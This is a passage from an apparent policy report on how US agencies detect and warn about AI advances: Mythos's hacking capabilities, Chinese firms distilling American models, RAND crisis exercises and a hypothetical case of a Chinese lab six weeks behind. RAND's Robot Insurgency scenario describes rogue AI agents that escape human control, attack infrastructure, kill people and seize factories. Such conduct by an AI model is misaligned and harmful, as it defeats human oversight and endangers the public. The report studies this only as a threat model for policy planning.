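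Public accounts do not show whether CISA or Commerce heard first, or what either told the White House. Anthropic's Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Çelebi (2026). It did so despite a dispute with the Pentagon that had led it to sue in March. The only public message from the NSA is the remark about classified systems that Senator Warner attributed to General Rudd.

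The president's senior staff were paying attention within days of the announcement, but officials spent much of April negotiating over which agencies could use the model. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA, which advises banks, power companies and hospitals on their defences, still had no access to the model those organisations were worried about. It had also lost more than a third of its workforce. The executive order came eight weeks after the announcement.

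The restrictions that followed may have made the next warning less likely. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to get around. OpenAI then limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. The government learned about Mythos early because a company chose to tell it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that companies may become wary of showing off their most capable models.

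### How large was the Mythos jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one score and compares it with the trend since early 2025. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An analyst who extended the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos in about November 2026, and possibly as late as May 2027.

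The improvement in finding new flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million worth of use, so people were searching much harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer tool whose code other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in finding flaws are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

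A government tester could easily have missed the jump. Testers had looked at two versions of Mythos Preview, and the early one was only about as good as GPT-5.5. An agency that tested only the early version would have reported a modest advance just before Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. Several tests that people first used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, and only newer, harder tests showed the difference.

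CAISI and the NSA both got access to Mythos quickly, and either could have told the White House how strong it was. The NIC and the Energy Department's laboratories do not appear in the public accounts. But even an office with no access to Anthropic could have used the British figures. In February it could have told the White House to expect a model with dangerous hacking skills within the year, and recommended arranging CISA's access in advance. The date it predicted would probably have been too late, but the preparations would still have been right.

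### Copying American models through their answers

A company can imitate a rival's model without stealing the model file. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, explains that developers can prompt one model to produce large amounts of text and then train another on it. This practice, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but American companies object when a competitor does it secretly with their models.

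- 2024: Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security.
- January 2025: David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.
- February 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published accounts of copying attempts. Anthropic's described more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, which it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.
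- 23 April 2026: The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of copying on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department also told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported.
- June 2026: Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same month that Anthropic released it.
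- 8 September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory naming six Chinese companies.

Here too, nobody has said publicly which agency learned of the copying first. Sacks's remark shows that someone in the White House believed the accusation by January 2025, but he could have heard it from OpenAI, from an intelligence agency or from the news. What happened inside the government over the next year is also unknown.

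The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. It lists the American models that several of the companies copied and describes how they hid their requests, for instance by routing them through resellers. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the copying is different from directing it, and reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

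The agencies' list of twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied to train R1 and V3 needs correcting or explaining. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1 and so cannot have helped to train the original version. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but as written the list exaggerates how far copying can explain the January 2025 surprise.

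The advisory came late as a warning to companies. Anthropic had published its own account more than six months earlier, on 23 February, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). ASIS International reported that Kratsios had promised in April to share information about such attempts with American developers, so they may have received some details privately. The agencies recommended better detection, more intelligence sharing and subtly altered answers for suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who looked suspicious would also get worse answers without knowing it.

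A president would have needed a different document, about what the copying meant for China's future progress. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' method, as the agencies claim, their models should stay fairly close behind released American models, but fall further behind the best American models if companies stop releasing them. The NSA could contribute intelligence on the copiers, and CAISI could use private tests to check whether the copied abilities held up on unfamiliar problems. The NIC, or a joint center if one existed, would be the natural place to combine the two. The Energy Department's laboratories could estimate how much computing power the copying had saved.

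### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

RAND has tried to find out what officials would want to know in hypothetical AI crises. By October 2025 it had run 52 "Day After AGI" exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record which questions the players' decisions depended on and what tools or plans they wished they had.

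In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company asks for direct government support, saying its system has passed a threshold it considers AGI. Predd and colleagues report that players had no good way to judge whether either technical claim was true. Players also wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were more willing to seek an agreement with Beijing.

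RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside human control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

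The players most wanted to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to shut down networks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that the players saw these responses as incompatible, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the right response in the second. The players also asked whether more attacks were coming, which machines were vulnerable and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

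Many players doubted that the government could analyse an unfamiliar AI model fast enough to answer such questions. Most of the people who could do this analysis work for AI companies, and much of the evidence would be on networks the government does not own. Warning before a crisis poses a similar problem, but with more time to solve it.

Role-play is good for finding out what decision-makers will ask, and a warning agency could use those questions to choose its indicators. For example, if officials will want to know whether a company's AGI claim is true, someone should settle on a test before a company makes the claim. But RAND's designers decide what happens in each scenario, so the exercises cannot show how likely those events are. The exercises also skip most of the steps from sign to warning, because players receive the intelligence in a briefing at the start. They do not test whether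 any agency would have noticed the Chinese program or persuaded a busy president to read about it.

The players in Robot Insurgency were not typical of a real meeting either. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND calls the results an initial view and plans to compare many more runs before recommending policies.

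### An invented case: six weeks apart

In this hypothetical case, an American company's unreleased model begins to do most of the company's AI research on 1 March 2027. Nothing goes wrong at the lab, the company tells nobody, and it has no plans to release the model. On 12 April a Chinese laboratory publishes a paper on a new technique and mentions that an AI system designed and ran most of the experiments. The laboratory doesn't release the system.

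The Chinese laboratory might have stolen the American model, learned the method from an employee who disclosed it, got there independently or exaggerated what its system did. Distillation would be unlikely, because the laboratory could not have queried a model that the company had never released. The six-week gap would also be unusually short. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it described the model as three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

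The table assumes that the law and the agencies are as they were in December 2026, except that the joint center already exists. The delays are rough guesses.

| Candidate | First sign | Delay after 1 March | Likely mistake | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | The Chinese paper | Six to seven weeks | Reporting that China has taken the lead | Clayton, then the president through the daily briefing |
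| NSA | Intercepted messages about a theft, or the company's report of a break-in | Two to eight weeks if there was a theft, and much longer if not | Assuming that the theft explains everything | General Rudd, then the Pentagon's leaders |
| CAISI | The American model, if the company offers it; otherwise the Chinese paper | Anything from days to months | Dismissing the Chinese paper as an exaggeration | The acting director, then the Commerce Secretary |
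| Energy Department laboratories | A request from another agency to study the paper | Eight to ten weeks | Deciding that the Chinese lacked the computing power | The department's intelligence chief, then the Energy Secretary |
| Joint center | Whichever of these signs its members see first | Two to seven weeks | Agreeing on wording too vague to act on | Whoever its founding order names |

The NIC would probably be the first to get a paper to the president, since an officer can collect the agencies' views in a day when necessary. But its analysts would be comparing the Chinese system with the American models they knew about, so China would seem to be ahead. They might also have expected the competition to play out over years. According to The Cipher Brief, the 2026 threat assessment describes China as trying to become the most influential AI power by 2030. A president who read that China was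 suddenly ahead might push American companies to go faster, as the more worried players did in Two Moonshots, even though one of those companies had reached the same point six weeks earlier.

The NSA could be the first to notice if hackers copied the model in mid-March and sent it to a server the agency was already watching. But it might know little beyond the theft itself. Chinese hackers attack American companies constantly, and they might have stolen an older model while the laboratory developed its own system. The Robot Insurgency players showed how much this distinction matters. Better security at the American company might slow the Chinese down if they stole the ability, but it would come too late if they developed it themselves, and the president might then want to talk to Beijing. The news would also go first to the Pentagon, whose leaders would naturally think about the military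 response.

CAISI's result would depend almost entirely on whether the company offered it the model in the first week of March. If so, its staff would know about the advance before anyone else in the government, provided they measured how much the model sped up research as well as how it scored on tests. Otherwise, they would first learn of something unusual from the Chinese paper and would have no Chinese model to download. They would be tempted to disbelieve the paper, because by their own measurements China usually trails by six or eight months and should not have the most advanced research system in the world.

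The laboratories would get involved late because no one pays them to watch for this. Once asked, Oak Ridge's engineers could estimate the Chinese laboratory's computing power well and might well conclude that it was too small to train such a system. That would be useful evidence of theft, because running a stolen model takes much less computing power than training one. But an analyst who overlooked the possibility of theft could conclude from the same estimate that the Chinese system did not exist. The finding would then have to pass through the Energy Department, where officials running the Genesis Mission might be more excited than alarmed by an AI that does research.

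At a joint center, the people holding these separate pieces of evidence could correct each other in an afternoon. The Energy engineer could point out that the computing estimate was consistent with a theft, and the NSA analyst could identify the file that had left the country. Their first draft might be very good, but getting five agencies to approve it could reduce it to a statement that AI progress was accelerating in both countries, which is accurate but would not help a president decide what to do.

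Even the joint center would not have known about the American model unless the company had told it. Suppose the company had phoned CAISI on 2 March. CAISI could have measured the model's effect on research, the NSA could have watched for attempts to steal it, and the company could have tightened its security while there was still something to protect. When the Chinese paper appeared, analysts would have known what to compare it with. But somebody would still have had to tell the NSA what CAISI had found, ask the NIC what else was known about the Chinese laboratory, and take one answer to the president.
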